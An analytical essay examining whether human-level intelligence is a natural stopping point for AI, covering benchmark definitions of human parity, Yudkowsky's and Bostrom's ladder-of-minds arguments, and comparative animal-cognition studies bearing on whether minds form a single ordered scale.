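# Intelligence beyond the human range: is "human level" a special point for AI?

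## What "human level" means and what is being claimed

In artificial intelligence (AI), "human level" means performance equal to that of people, on one task or across many. Forecasters give dates for it, and companies measure their products against it. The phrase often leads people to picture machine intelligence rising towards human ability and then levelling off. A well-known reply is that humans occupy a short stretch of a much longer scale, and that there is no reason to expect AI to stop there. It is often illustrated with a ladder that has mice near the bottom and geniuses just above ordinary people. The strength of this reply depends on what "human level" means and which of several claims its defenders are making.

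### A landmark that moves

People care about human level partly because a machine at that level could replace humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that the profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". The paper also reports the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more practical reason, that humans give researchers a concrete target to test against.

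Companies go further and use people as a unit of measurement. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI judged its best systems to be more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. It also measured software tasks by how long they take a person. By that measure, AI had gone in a few years from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to handle tasks of days or weeks soon. This unit is hard to interpret for tasks longer than a human career, and OpenAI said it did not know how to think about systems that could do what would take a person centuries.

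Even within that span, "human level" depends on which people are meant. In chess, the average adult knows the moves at best. A trained expert, such as a master with ten years of tournament experience, beats that adult every time, and the best living player beats most masters almost as reliably. The standard could also be humanity working together, but in chess that isn't necessarily a higher one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet. Large organisations, by contrast, routinely build airliners, which no single person could do. A "human-level" chess program could match any of these standards. Chess programs had long been better than the average adult by the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, a match the neuroscientist Christof Koch recalls in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass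 Our Own?*

What counts as impressive also changes. The mathematician I. J. Good noticed that many chess ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people regarded mastery of chess as a high point of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then gave that status to other abilities.

In modern tests, "human level" also depends on which humans set the standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The organisation behind it set a human standard by having about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions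 than the median player on 96% of the levels. When OpenAI announced the model, it quoted the testers' verdict that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The standard had earlier been the second-best player on each level, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median because one unusually efficient run could set the standard. Astra's 96% would very likely have been lower against the second-best player, even if the model had played exactly the same way.

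Such a comparison should also state how the machine was tested. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The 96% figure comes from the second, more generous set-up.

Sometimes the human standard is lower than a headline suggests. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at a series of tasks with a robot dog. The teams were Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with a roboticist.

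"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, an expert or the best person, so a claim about it means little without a stated standard. The human range on a given task runs from the weakest to the best human performers. A system can be within that range on one task, above it on another and below it on a third.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. This is close to Google DeepMind's definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, and it doesn't specify which people or what counts as "most" tasks. ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that had a huge store of skills but learned new ones slowly would meet DeepMind's definition but not ARC Prize's, which helps explain why people who agree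 about a model's test scores can still disagree about whether it is AGI. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, even after its 99.9% score, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

The idea of superintelligence dates back at least to 1965, when Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast was wrong, though the definition has lasted better.

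The usual definition of superintelligence now comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". This is slightly looser than Good's definition, since "virtually all" permits a few exceptions. Both definitions exclude calculators and chess programs, which beat everyone at only one thing. They also don't require a total score for intelligence, because a machine far better than every person at every intellectual task would be superintelligent however the tasks were weighted.

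Bostrom also distinguishes two human baselines. A machine might first roughly match one human being, and only later match the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom reserves the term "strong superintelligence" for a level well beyond the second baseline. A machine could also be far above a human without having deeper thoughts. In Koch's account of Bostrom's book, a superintelligence could be better in quality, could be a large team of Einsteins, or could simply be fast, arriving within an hour at the theory of general relativity that took Einstein a decade.

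### Places, distances and separate dimensions

Words like "above", "far" and "short stretch" all presuppose some kind of scale, and they do not all presuppose the same kind.

Places in a marathon show only the order in which runners finished, so the gap between second and third could be a second or half an hour. Finishing times also show the size of each gap, and a ten-minute gap is twice a five-minute gap wherever in the field it falls.

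The distance between two AI ratings can have an exact meaning. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates programs that control robots so that a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. A lead of *d* points means odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra stood at 2051 points and π0, the leader of two years before, at about 1250. The gap of 801 points gives Astra odds of roughly 100 to 1. These are odds of winning, and they don't imply that Astra has a hundred times the skill.

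Chilson and Schwitzgebel think comparing general intelligence is like comparing flats. If one flat is cheaper, another is larger and a third is nearer to work, ranking them requires deciding how much rent, floor space and travelling time each matter. Two sensible tenants can decide differently, and they have to agree only if one flat is cheaper, larger and nearer to work than the rest. In their view, general intelligence spans a great many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to weigh them.

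### Three claims that are easy to run together

The reply to the levelling-off picture contains at least three claims. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

**Ability far above the human range is possible.** Koch argues that no natural law makes human beings as intelligent as they could be, and that no known principle prevents an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive. This claim makes sense even if humans and AI can only be compared on one task at a time.

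**The human range is a short stretch of the scale.** This claim requires meaningful distances, and someone has to say what those distances measure. A ranking alone is not enough. If we know only that a mouse ranks below an average adult, and the adult below Einstein, we could draw the adult and Einstein close together or far apart, and either drawing would fit the facts.

**AI progress will not pause at human level.** This is a claim about engineering and time. Good made an early version of it in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. The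 doubling was a hunch, but it is the kind of estimate the claim needs, because it is about how much more effort the next step takes.

That effort depends on how developers train AI systems. A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. The model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more likely. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure rewarded a simulated robot for behaviour that helped it move around, then found that the trained program could make a real robot walk. People wrote most of the text used in pretraining, whereas a reward can come from a simulator or the score of a game. Whether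 progress slows near human ability may depend on that difference.

AI would cross a short human range quickly only if its speed of progress held up, and the length of the range is no evidence about that speed. To see how a claim about length differs from a claim about time, suppose that 1,000 points is the most any possible player could score in a game, and that the points are meaningful distances.

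| People score | AI's progress | The only true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 500 | Climbs to 300 and stays there for decades | Far higher ability is possible |
| 950 to 990 | Climbs to 970 and stays there for decades | The human range is short |
| 100 to 990 | Gains 50 points a year until it reaches 1,000 | Progress does not pause in the human range |

If people range from 100 to 500, there is plenty of room above the best of them, but they cover two fifths of the scale and AI gets stuck within their range. If people range from 950 to 990, the human range is tiny and there is almost no room above it. Real games can also leave little room above human play. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be much better.

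In the last row, AI passes the best player without slowing and stops ten points later because that is the maximum score. Anyone who uses "no pause" to mean that AI will go far beyond the best person is also making the possibility claim, and has to defend both claims.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI plays chess better than any person, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis. But leading language models did badly in simulated tests of chores that most adults do without thinking. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), none finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 tries. That weakness may not last, since by Playground's index the best robot controller's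 odds of beating π0 have doubled about every five weeks since September.

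## The ladder of minds and the argument behind it

A ladder of minds is a drawing that ranks animals, people and possible machines on one line from less to more intelligent. The best-known one comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes two horizontal lines from Yudkowsky's lectures. One runs from the "village idiot", a stock figure of very low intelligence, to Einstein. Yudkowsky thinks this line suits everyday life but is parochial. The other has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and continues to the right with nobody on it.

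A third drawing in the essay is based on an observation by Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI. He had noticed that some academics who discussed transhumanism (the enhancement of people by technology) seemed to space minds evenly along a line: mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman, Einstein. On that line, the step from an average human to a professor is as long as the step from a mouse to a chimp. Einstein also ranks above the transhuman, which may be a joke at the academics' expense.

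Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the crowded line at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless. He thought the right-hand side belonged to things like a Jupiter Brain, a planet-sized computer.

### Bostrom's train

Nick Bostrom reused the crowded line in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added AI to it. Bostrom needed it for an argument about speed, which the book writes as a ratio:

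rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom quotes another passage by Yudkowsky, in which AI slowly surpasses mice and chimpanzees, but everyone still calls it dumb because it can't speak fluently or write science papers. Yudkowsky's AI then crosses the small gap from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. Bostrom concludes that people may overlook progress in systems below human level and so overestimate recalcitrance.

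That is a modest point about perception, but Bostrom goes further in the caption to the drawing. He writes that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will "almost certainly" be harder and take longer than improving that machine until it far surpasses everyone. The drawing can't establish how hard either step will be, and Bostrom is more cautious in the main text. He writes there that it is difficult to predict how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first human-level AI, and he looks to other sources of quick gains, such as more computers and a vast amount of reading.

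In the book, Bostrom also compares AI progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, then a chimp, then a village idiot, and passes the physicist Edward Witten a few moments later. A participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book in 2014, asked why engineers couldn't make the train stop, for example by fixing the AI's program permanently in its chips and giving it no radio. Whether that would work depends on engineering and human choices, not on where human level falls on the scale of intelligence.

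### Five premises

Yudkowsky doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it needs at least these:

1. Minds from mouse to human have an order, from less to more intelligent.
2. People differ little from one another in brain design, compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees.
3. Distance in brain design tracks distance in ability.
4. Nothing marks the best human as the upper end of the scale.
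5. We think otherwise because we deal only with other humans.

The first three premises together support the claim that the human range is short. Premise 4 allows for ability far above that range, and premise 5 is meant to explain why the everyday picture seems natural. None of these premises is about how fast AI improves.

### Order and design

Most early readers seem to have accepted the order. On Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the original discussion, one wrote that everyone could agree on the sequence and that the problem was the scale. But another said that chimps can do many things village idiots can't, and a third mentioned a baboon that worked competently as a railway signalman in the nineteenth century. Such cases don't reverse the order, but they suggest that it holds only overall, and that it depends on how someone weighs different abilities. Animal experiments, and the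 writer Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions, challenge this premise much more strongly.

The order also depends on which humans count. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that human intelligence goes down to roughly zero in embryos and in patients in a permanent vegetative state. If they count, the human range may be longer than the distance from any human to a superintelligence. Bostrom therefore reads "human" as "normally functioning adult". This choice is sensible, but it partly determines how long the human range is.

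According to another endnote, the drawing uses a single line only for simplicity, and a shape in many dimensions could represent ability instead. This helps less than it might seem to. People may well form a tight cluster in such a space, but to say how tight, we'd have to decide how much a difference in language ability counts against a difference in navigation, which is the same problem we had with the three flats.

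The premise about brain design is better supported, though not by the evidence in the essay. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Bostrom makes a similar point about the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but have nearly identical brains. But one of Yudkowsky's readers noted that mice have the brain parts he lists too, so the list doesn't distinguish a mouse or a chimp from Einstein.

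Evolutionary history is better evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) that it took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, and about five million from chimps to humans. (Strictly, humans and chimps share an ancestor.) The difference between an average person and Einstein came from random variation within one species, with no further evolution. So people probably differ much less in design from one another than from chimps.

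### From design to ability

The argument's weakest step is from design to ability, and Bostrom's own account of human origins counts against it. On the first page of *Superintelligence*, he writes that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to a great leap in cognitive ability. In his talk, he illustrates the leap by comparing Witten with Kanzi, an ape that had learned 200 symbols. He says their brains are "basically the same thing" because the 250,000 generations since their last common ancestor were too few for complicated new machinery to evolve.

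If minor changes can turn an ape into a physicist, the small differences between two people might matter a great deal too. A defender of the ladder can correctly reply that Kanzi's brain differs more from Witten's than any two people's brains differ from each other, but a smaller difference in design can have a larger effect. The comparison between Kanzi and Witten is much better evidence for premise 4. If small changes to a brain once increased intelligence so much, further changes might increase it more, in which case the best human is unlikely to be the limit.

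Small changes can have large effects when they cross a threshold. A bridge that stops a metre short of the far bank has almost the same design as one that reaches it, but nobody can cross the shorter one. Bostrom describes a possible AI with one part that uses specialised tricks and another that reasons generally. While the general part gives worse answers than the tricks, improving it makes no visible difference. Once its answers are better, the whole system improves rapidly, even though the programmers are working no harder. A similar threshold might separate people who can follow a long proof from people who can't.

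The drawing also has no units. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter than the reader, or three times, or ten times, and observed that each answer would be correct on some scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimp can solve 1 problem on a very long list, the village idiot 1,000 and Einstein 10,000. On an ordinary axis, the village idiot is 999 points above the chimp and 9,000 below Einstein, so Einstein is far off to the right, as Hofstadter wanted. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the score by ten, the same scores put the village idiot three steps above the chimp and only one below Einstein, which looks much more like Yudkowsky's drawing.

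Agreeing on units wouldn't settle the spacing either, because it also depends on which abilities the axis counts. Another reader compared three choices:

| Ability that counts most | Resulting picture |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Chimp, typical person and Einstein are close together |
| Language | Typical person and Einstein are close, with the chimp well to the left |
| Theoretical physics | Chimp and typical person are close, with Einstein far to the right |

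Anna Salamon, also in the Overcoming Bias discussion, distinguished between a graph of how much design effort it takes to build a mind and a graph of how much the mind can accomplish. The gap between chimps and humans is obviously far larger than the gap between two humans when measured by design effort, but Salamon thought this was less obvious when measured by accomplishment, especially on an ordinary axis.

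Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as the commenters thought. A measure that is biased enough, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can put Einstein as far ahead as you like. Accomplishment also depends on opportunity. If one of two identical Einsteins is in an asylum and the other is free to do physics, only the free one will look like a genius. This example shows that people of equal ability can accomplish very different amounts, but not that people who had the same opportunities are close in ability.

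Yudkowsky also imagined a virus that killed so many clever people that the whole IQ distribution shifted down by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, because people who would otherwise have managed a McDonald's would grow up as the bright ones and get the training. This is a plausible account of who would fill the jobs, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether those physicists could have discovered general relativity.

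One advantage of using design effort as the axis is that AI forecasts are about effort. If it takes little work to get AI from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, the size of the gap between them in physics hardly matters. But the evidence that it takes little work comes from evolution, and engineers needn't follow the same route. In his 2015 talk, Bostrom described AI learning to navigate cluttered places as well as a mouse long before it surpassed the physicist Edward Witten. AI hasn't followed that order, since it is now much better at advanced mathematics than at household chores.

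### Everyday abilities and deliberate reasoning

A reader who posted one of the most detailed objections on Overcoming Bias agreed with Yudkowsky about a good deal. Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native language as children without formal teaching, could work out what other people wanted and believed, knew roughly how solid objects behave, and picked up the customs around them. Chimps have some of these abilities, but much of human language and culture may be well beyond them. However, the reader argued that Einstein may be much further from the village idiot in conscious, step-by-step reasoning than the drawing shows. People who master the methods of reasoning their culture has built up and use them for hours every day get much further ahead than their basic abilities alone would suggest.

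The reader's figures contradict each other. The reader says that people who are good at reasoning do more of it in thirty minutes than a person of average IQ does in a lifetime, but also that the best of them do only as much in a day as the village idiot does in six months. Together, these figures would make the village idiot a far more productive thinker than the average person. They are guesses, and the objection is better without them.

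Another commenter replied that biological differences between people are small, so the huge differences in what they accomplish must come largely from other factors. This defends the premise about brain design but weakens the premise that ability corresponds to that design, since people with nearly the same brains can end up reasoning very differently. The first reader answered that for anyone building an AI, a large gap in reasoning matters whatever its cause.

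That seems right. The objection supports a short human range in everyday abilities but counts against one in deliberate reasoning, which includes mathematics and science. On those tasks, an AI that had just matched a weak human performer could still be far below the best, and only measurement can show how far. None of this suggests that Einstein's ability is a limit. If learned methods make so much difference, better methods might take a mind further.

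### The empty part of the line

Yudkowsky argues that Einstein can't be the upper end because human brains evolved for other work, such as chasing deer and arguing for a larger share of the meat. He compares doing physics with such a brain to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, summarises Bostrom's similar view that humans are the dumbest animals capable of building a global community. A later comment on Overcoming Bias supports this view by arguing that if much less intelligence had been enough for technological progress, our ancestors would have made that progress before us.

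These are good reasons to doubt that humans are at a maximum, but they don't show how far the line continues. Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that AI might one day hit a "wall" of growing complexity that humans may face too. That could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are bigger than ours, aren't superintelligent. In the discussion guide *Superintelligence 8*, a critic of Bostrom asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse.

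The minds at the far right of the line in Yudkowsky's essay come from fiction. They include galactic overminds and Deep Thought, a computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels that started from "I think therefore I am" and deduced rice pudding and income tax before anyone could switch it off. Yudkowsky admits that this is "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence", but still thinks science fiction helps people imagine a world beyond their own era. It probably does, but fiction is not evidence of how far above Einstein a mind could be. Wait But Why (2015), a popular blog, redrew the line as a staircase, on which a machine just two steps above us does things we could never understand. The staircase suggests that the steps are equal in height, but nobody has measured even the step from chimps to humans.

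The premise that we deal only with other humans explains why people might believe the everyday picture even if it were false, but it isn't evidence that the picture is false. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky, who first heard of Jupiter Brains at the age of twelve and might believe his own picture for that reason even if it were false. The essay adds that a chimp couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the difference between them is small, since someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can't tell a club player from Kasparov even though Kasparov would win a game between them.

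### How the spacing fixes the forecast

Alexander's FAQ shows how much depends on the spacing between minds. It arranges the same minds in two different ways on an invented "IQ" scale, with a warning that IQ doesn't work like this. In both versions, AI is as smart as a rat in 2020 and gains two points a year.

| Mind | Score, original spacing | Year AI reaches it | Score, new spacing | Year AI reaches it |
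|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

(With the original spacing, AI should reach the chimp in 2030, since 20 points take ten years. The later intervals are correct.)

The time AI takes to cross the human range is the range's width in points divided by the points AI gains per year. Going from the village idiot to Einstein takes 140/2 = 70 years with the original spacing and 10/2 = 5 years with the new one. Alexander concludes that the original spacing would give people fifty years between average-human AI and Einstein-level AI to test and correct the machines, while the new spacing would give them one.

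But changing the labels can't change when a machine matches Einstein. If AI really needed 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, the new scale would show it gaining 10 points in 70 years, or a seventh of a point a year, and progress would seem to have almost stopped at human level. The short forecast assumes that AI gains points steadily on the new scale, and that needs evidence.

One of the two kinds of evidence Alexander offers is the board game Go. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old only with a large head start, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. This is evidence about speed, but only for one game, and going from child level to champion level still took almost two decades.

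The other is evolution, but the new spacing isn't proportional to evolutionary time. The fifty million years from rat to chimp get 30 points, while the five million from chimp to average human get 38. In proportion, those five million would get only 3. Alexander must also have judged how much smarter people are than chimps. If ability helps set that gap, it should also help set the gap between the average person and Einstein.

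## What animal minds show about a single order

Yudkowsky puts mice, chimpanzees and people on a line in order of intelligence, then extends the line past humans. Researchers can check only the part with real animals on it, because the part past humans is empty. The extension has no basis if mice, chimpanzees and people don't form a single order.

### The scale of nature

The idea of such an order goes back nearly 2,400 years to Aristotle, who suggested a *scala naturae*, or scale of nature, with living things arranged from lower to higher. According to *Early comparative psychology*, researchers who compared the minds of different species took a version of it for granted from Darwin's day until about the 1930s. They called it the phylogenetic scale, and it ran from the stupidest animals to the brightest.

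In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that the scale makes no sense in evolutionary terms, because evolution produces a branching tree. Dewey (2007) explains the point with the sequence rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor humans from chimpanzees. Their lineages have evolved separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their abilities to form a smooth progression in which a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat.

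This is right about ancestry, but it doesn't rule out a ranking. Human cousins don't descend from one another either, and we can still rank them by height. The tree removes the presumption that an order must exist and that the animals closest to us must be near the top. Greenberg, a psychologist who replied to Hodos and Campbell, wanted to keep a modified scale with levels of complexity.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail went much further than Hodos and Campbell. He argued that vertebrates other than humans don't differ in intelligence at all, and that humans differ from the rest because only they have a device for language (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*). On this view, the mouse and the chimp belong at the same point on the line. Most of his colleagues rejected the idea, but it is hard to dismiss his point that an animal can fail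 a test because it is frightened, has poor eyesight or doesn't want the food.

### Evidence for a rough order

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tests. In one, the animal learns that food is always in the same place, then sees it moved and has to resist searching the old place. In the other, the food is inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to reach round to the side instead of grabbing straight at it. Absolute brain size best predicted how well a species did.

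That looks like a single ranking by brain volume, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* points out that the sample included very few birds. In a later study, *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains*, all three bird species did about as well as apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size still predicted the scores when researchers compared birds only with other birds. So a bigger brain seems to help within a group, but a crow and an ape can get the same score with brains of very different sizes.

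Even among mammals, the trend may be narrower than it first seemed. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the test with the moved food, and that the link with brain size held only among them. But it had scores on this test for just three bird species, which is too few to say much about birds.

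Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, relied mainly on what primates do outside such tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research and counted reports of each species inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food. They took cases of deception from an existing collection. They also corrected the counts because scientists have studied some species far more than others. Across 62 species, those that scored high on one ability tended to score high on the rest.

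To measure the strength of this tendency, they calculated the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between species. Statisticians call a total like this a general factor because it accounts for much of the correlation between the scores. The total's correlation with each ability ran from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in each ability that the total captures, which is 55% for deception, 77% for tool use and 65% on average across all five abilities.

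Primates do have a rough order, though about a third of the differences don't follow it, and two species with similar totals can easily rank in the opposite order on a single ability. The order also differs from the old scale. Apes had the highest average, but the monkeys of Africa and Asia, the monkeys of the Americas, and lemurs and their relatives did not differ significantly from one another. The ability to score highly had evolved separately at least four times, in apes, baboons, macaques and capuchins, which are American monkeys and less closely related to us than any baboon.

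Reader and colleagues got equivalent results when they repeated the analysis without the great apes, and their totals also correlated with scores on laboratory tests. Both findings suggest that the results don't just reflect scientists noticing more cleverness in apes. But the study left humans out, so it can't show how far a person is above a chimp.

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed this work along with studies of differences between individuals. In mice, one factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in scores on a set of learning tests, and in people it typically explains about 40%. Comparisons between whole species of primates, and between species of birds, also point to a general factor. But studies that mixed individuals from several species gave weaker support. One used 17 tasks and 99 apes and monkeys from seven species,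 and found no general factor.

Burkart and colleagues suggest that scores for individuals are noisy, and that the species in these studies were so close in general ability that their special talents hid the order. If so, the order is clear between distant species and blurred between similar ones, so a drawing could rank a chimp against a mouse but not a gorilla against an orangutan. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, warn that the usual statistical methods for extracting a single factor can mislead when researchers misapply them.

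Researchers also disagree about what a general factor is. In a reply to the review, Barton (2017) calls general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Even if Barton is right, species can still be ranked on a ladder, since a ranking needs only scores. But people who use the ladder to forecast AI usually assume that minds contain something engineers could add more of, and a correlation across species doesn't show that such a thing exists.

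### Ayumu, food-storing birds and a wasp

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat university students at a memory test, which counts against a single ranking of minds that puts chimps well below people. Ayumu saw five numerals on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, then had to touch the squares in numerical order. Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time. The students succeeded only about 40% of the time, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, although they did as well as Ayumu when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds.

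But Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the people hadn't practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* quotes Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who called the original comparison a "basic methodological error". Two students they trained did substantially better than Ayumu.

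So the case is not evidence that chimps have better memories than people. It still counts a little against a single order of intelligence, because untrained students lost badly to a chimp, and the difference practice made was about as large as the supposed difference between the species.

Food-storing birds are a better-supported case of special talent. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) mention the exceptional memory of these birds, the navigation of homing pigeons and the communication of bees. Birds that live on food they have hidden may well remember hiding places better than most people do. But after Ayumu, we should test people on the same task, with the same practice, before concluding that the birds are better.

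A defender of the ladder can reasonably reply that these specialists' abilities typically don't carry over to problems they didn't evolve for. Burkart and colleagues make this point, and contrast such abilities with general intelligence, which involves flexibility and reasoning. Their extreme case is a digging wasp, which measures a hole before placing a larva in it with some prey. This looks like careful planning, but a wasp interrupted partway through has to start the whole sequence again, so it seems to be following a fixed routine.

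If the ladder ranks flexibility, the wasp belongs near the bottom however well it digs, and a bird's memory for seeds doesn't lift it above a person. This rescues the order, but at a price. The line no longer shows which mind will do better at a given task, and that is often what people want to know about an AI. (One routine in one kind of wasp doesn't show that insects in general are inflexible, either.)

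### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant took three to five hours to finish. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes. The other six were social, and tested learning from others, communication, and understanding what someone sees or intends. The table shows the share of correct responses on some of the 16 tasks.

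| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a hidden reward as it changes place | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
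| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children and the chimps tied overall on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. If humans were simply apes with more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both. Results also differed widely within the physical tasks, where the chimps were far better with the stick and the children were better at judging causes.

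The children's 38-point lead over the chimps in the social total, the most dramatic number in the study, depends heavily on one short task. The total averages three scales, and one of those scales consists only of the demonstration task, which had three trials. Without that scale, the children would score about 69% and the chimps about 49%, which is still a clear lead of 20 points.

Humans also designed and ran the tests, which may have favored the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no significant effect from using a human partner instead of one of the animal's own species, and that the children were shyer than the apes. They also mention that dogs do worse than chimps on physical tasks but better on social ones, so ranking the two raises the same problem as ranking the three flats.

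The chimps were ten years old on average and the children two and a half. By age ten, the children would presumably have been far ahead on nearly everything, so the comparison doesn't show that adult humans and chimps are equally capable. It leaves open where the children's later lead comes from.

### Brains and culture

Herrmann and colleagues call their answer the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Young children are unusually good at learning from other people, communicating with them and working out what they mean. They use these skills to pick up language, tools, counting and whatever else their group has developed over generations, and this transforms the rest of their thinking. The researchers expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

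Bostrom compares the ape Kanzi with the physicist Witten and attributes the gap between them to a small change in the brain. But Witten also inherited centuries of mathematics that no single brain produced, so the gap is larger than that change would create for one individual thinking alone. A similar improvement to an AI needn't lead to a similar gap.

Language models have already learned much of what humans know, through pretraining. An AI can gain a great deal this way, but only once. To get further, it has to discover things itself, as humans did, though it might do so much faster.

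Culture can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why some animals can absorb more of it than others. The chimps in the study had grown up in close contact with people, yet they solved only 10% of the problems after a demonstration. Learning from others also isn't clearly separate from the rest of intelligence. In Reader and colleagues' data, the primates that learned most from others also tended to use tools most. Burkart and colleagues argue that an animal has to practise alone what it has seen others do, so evolution can't easily improve social learning without improving individual learning too. But Reader and colleagues allow that humans may have later evolved special social skills.

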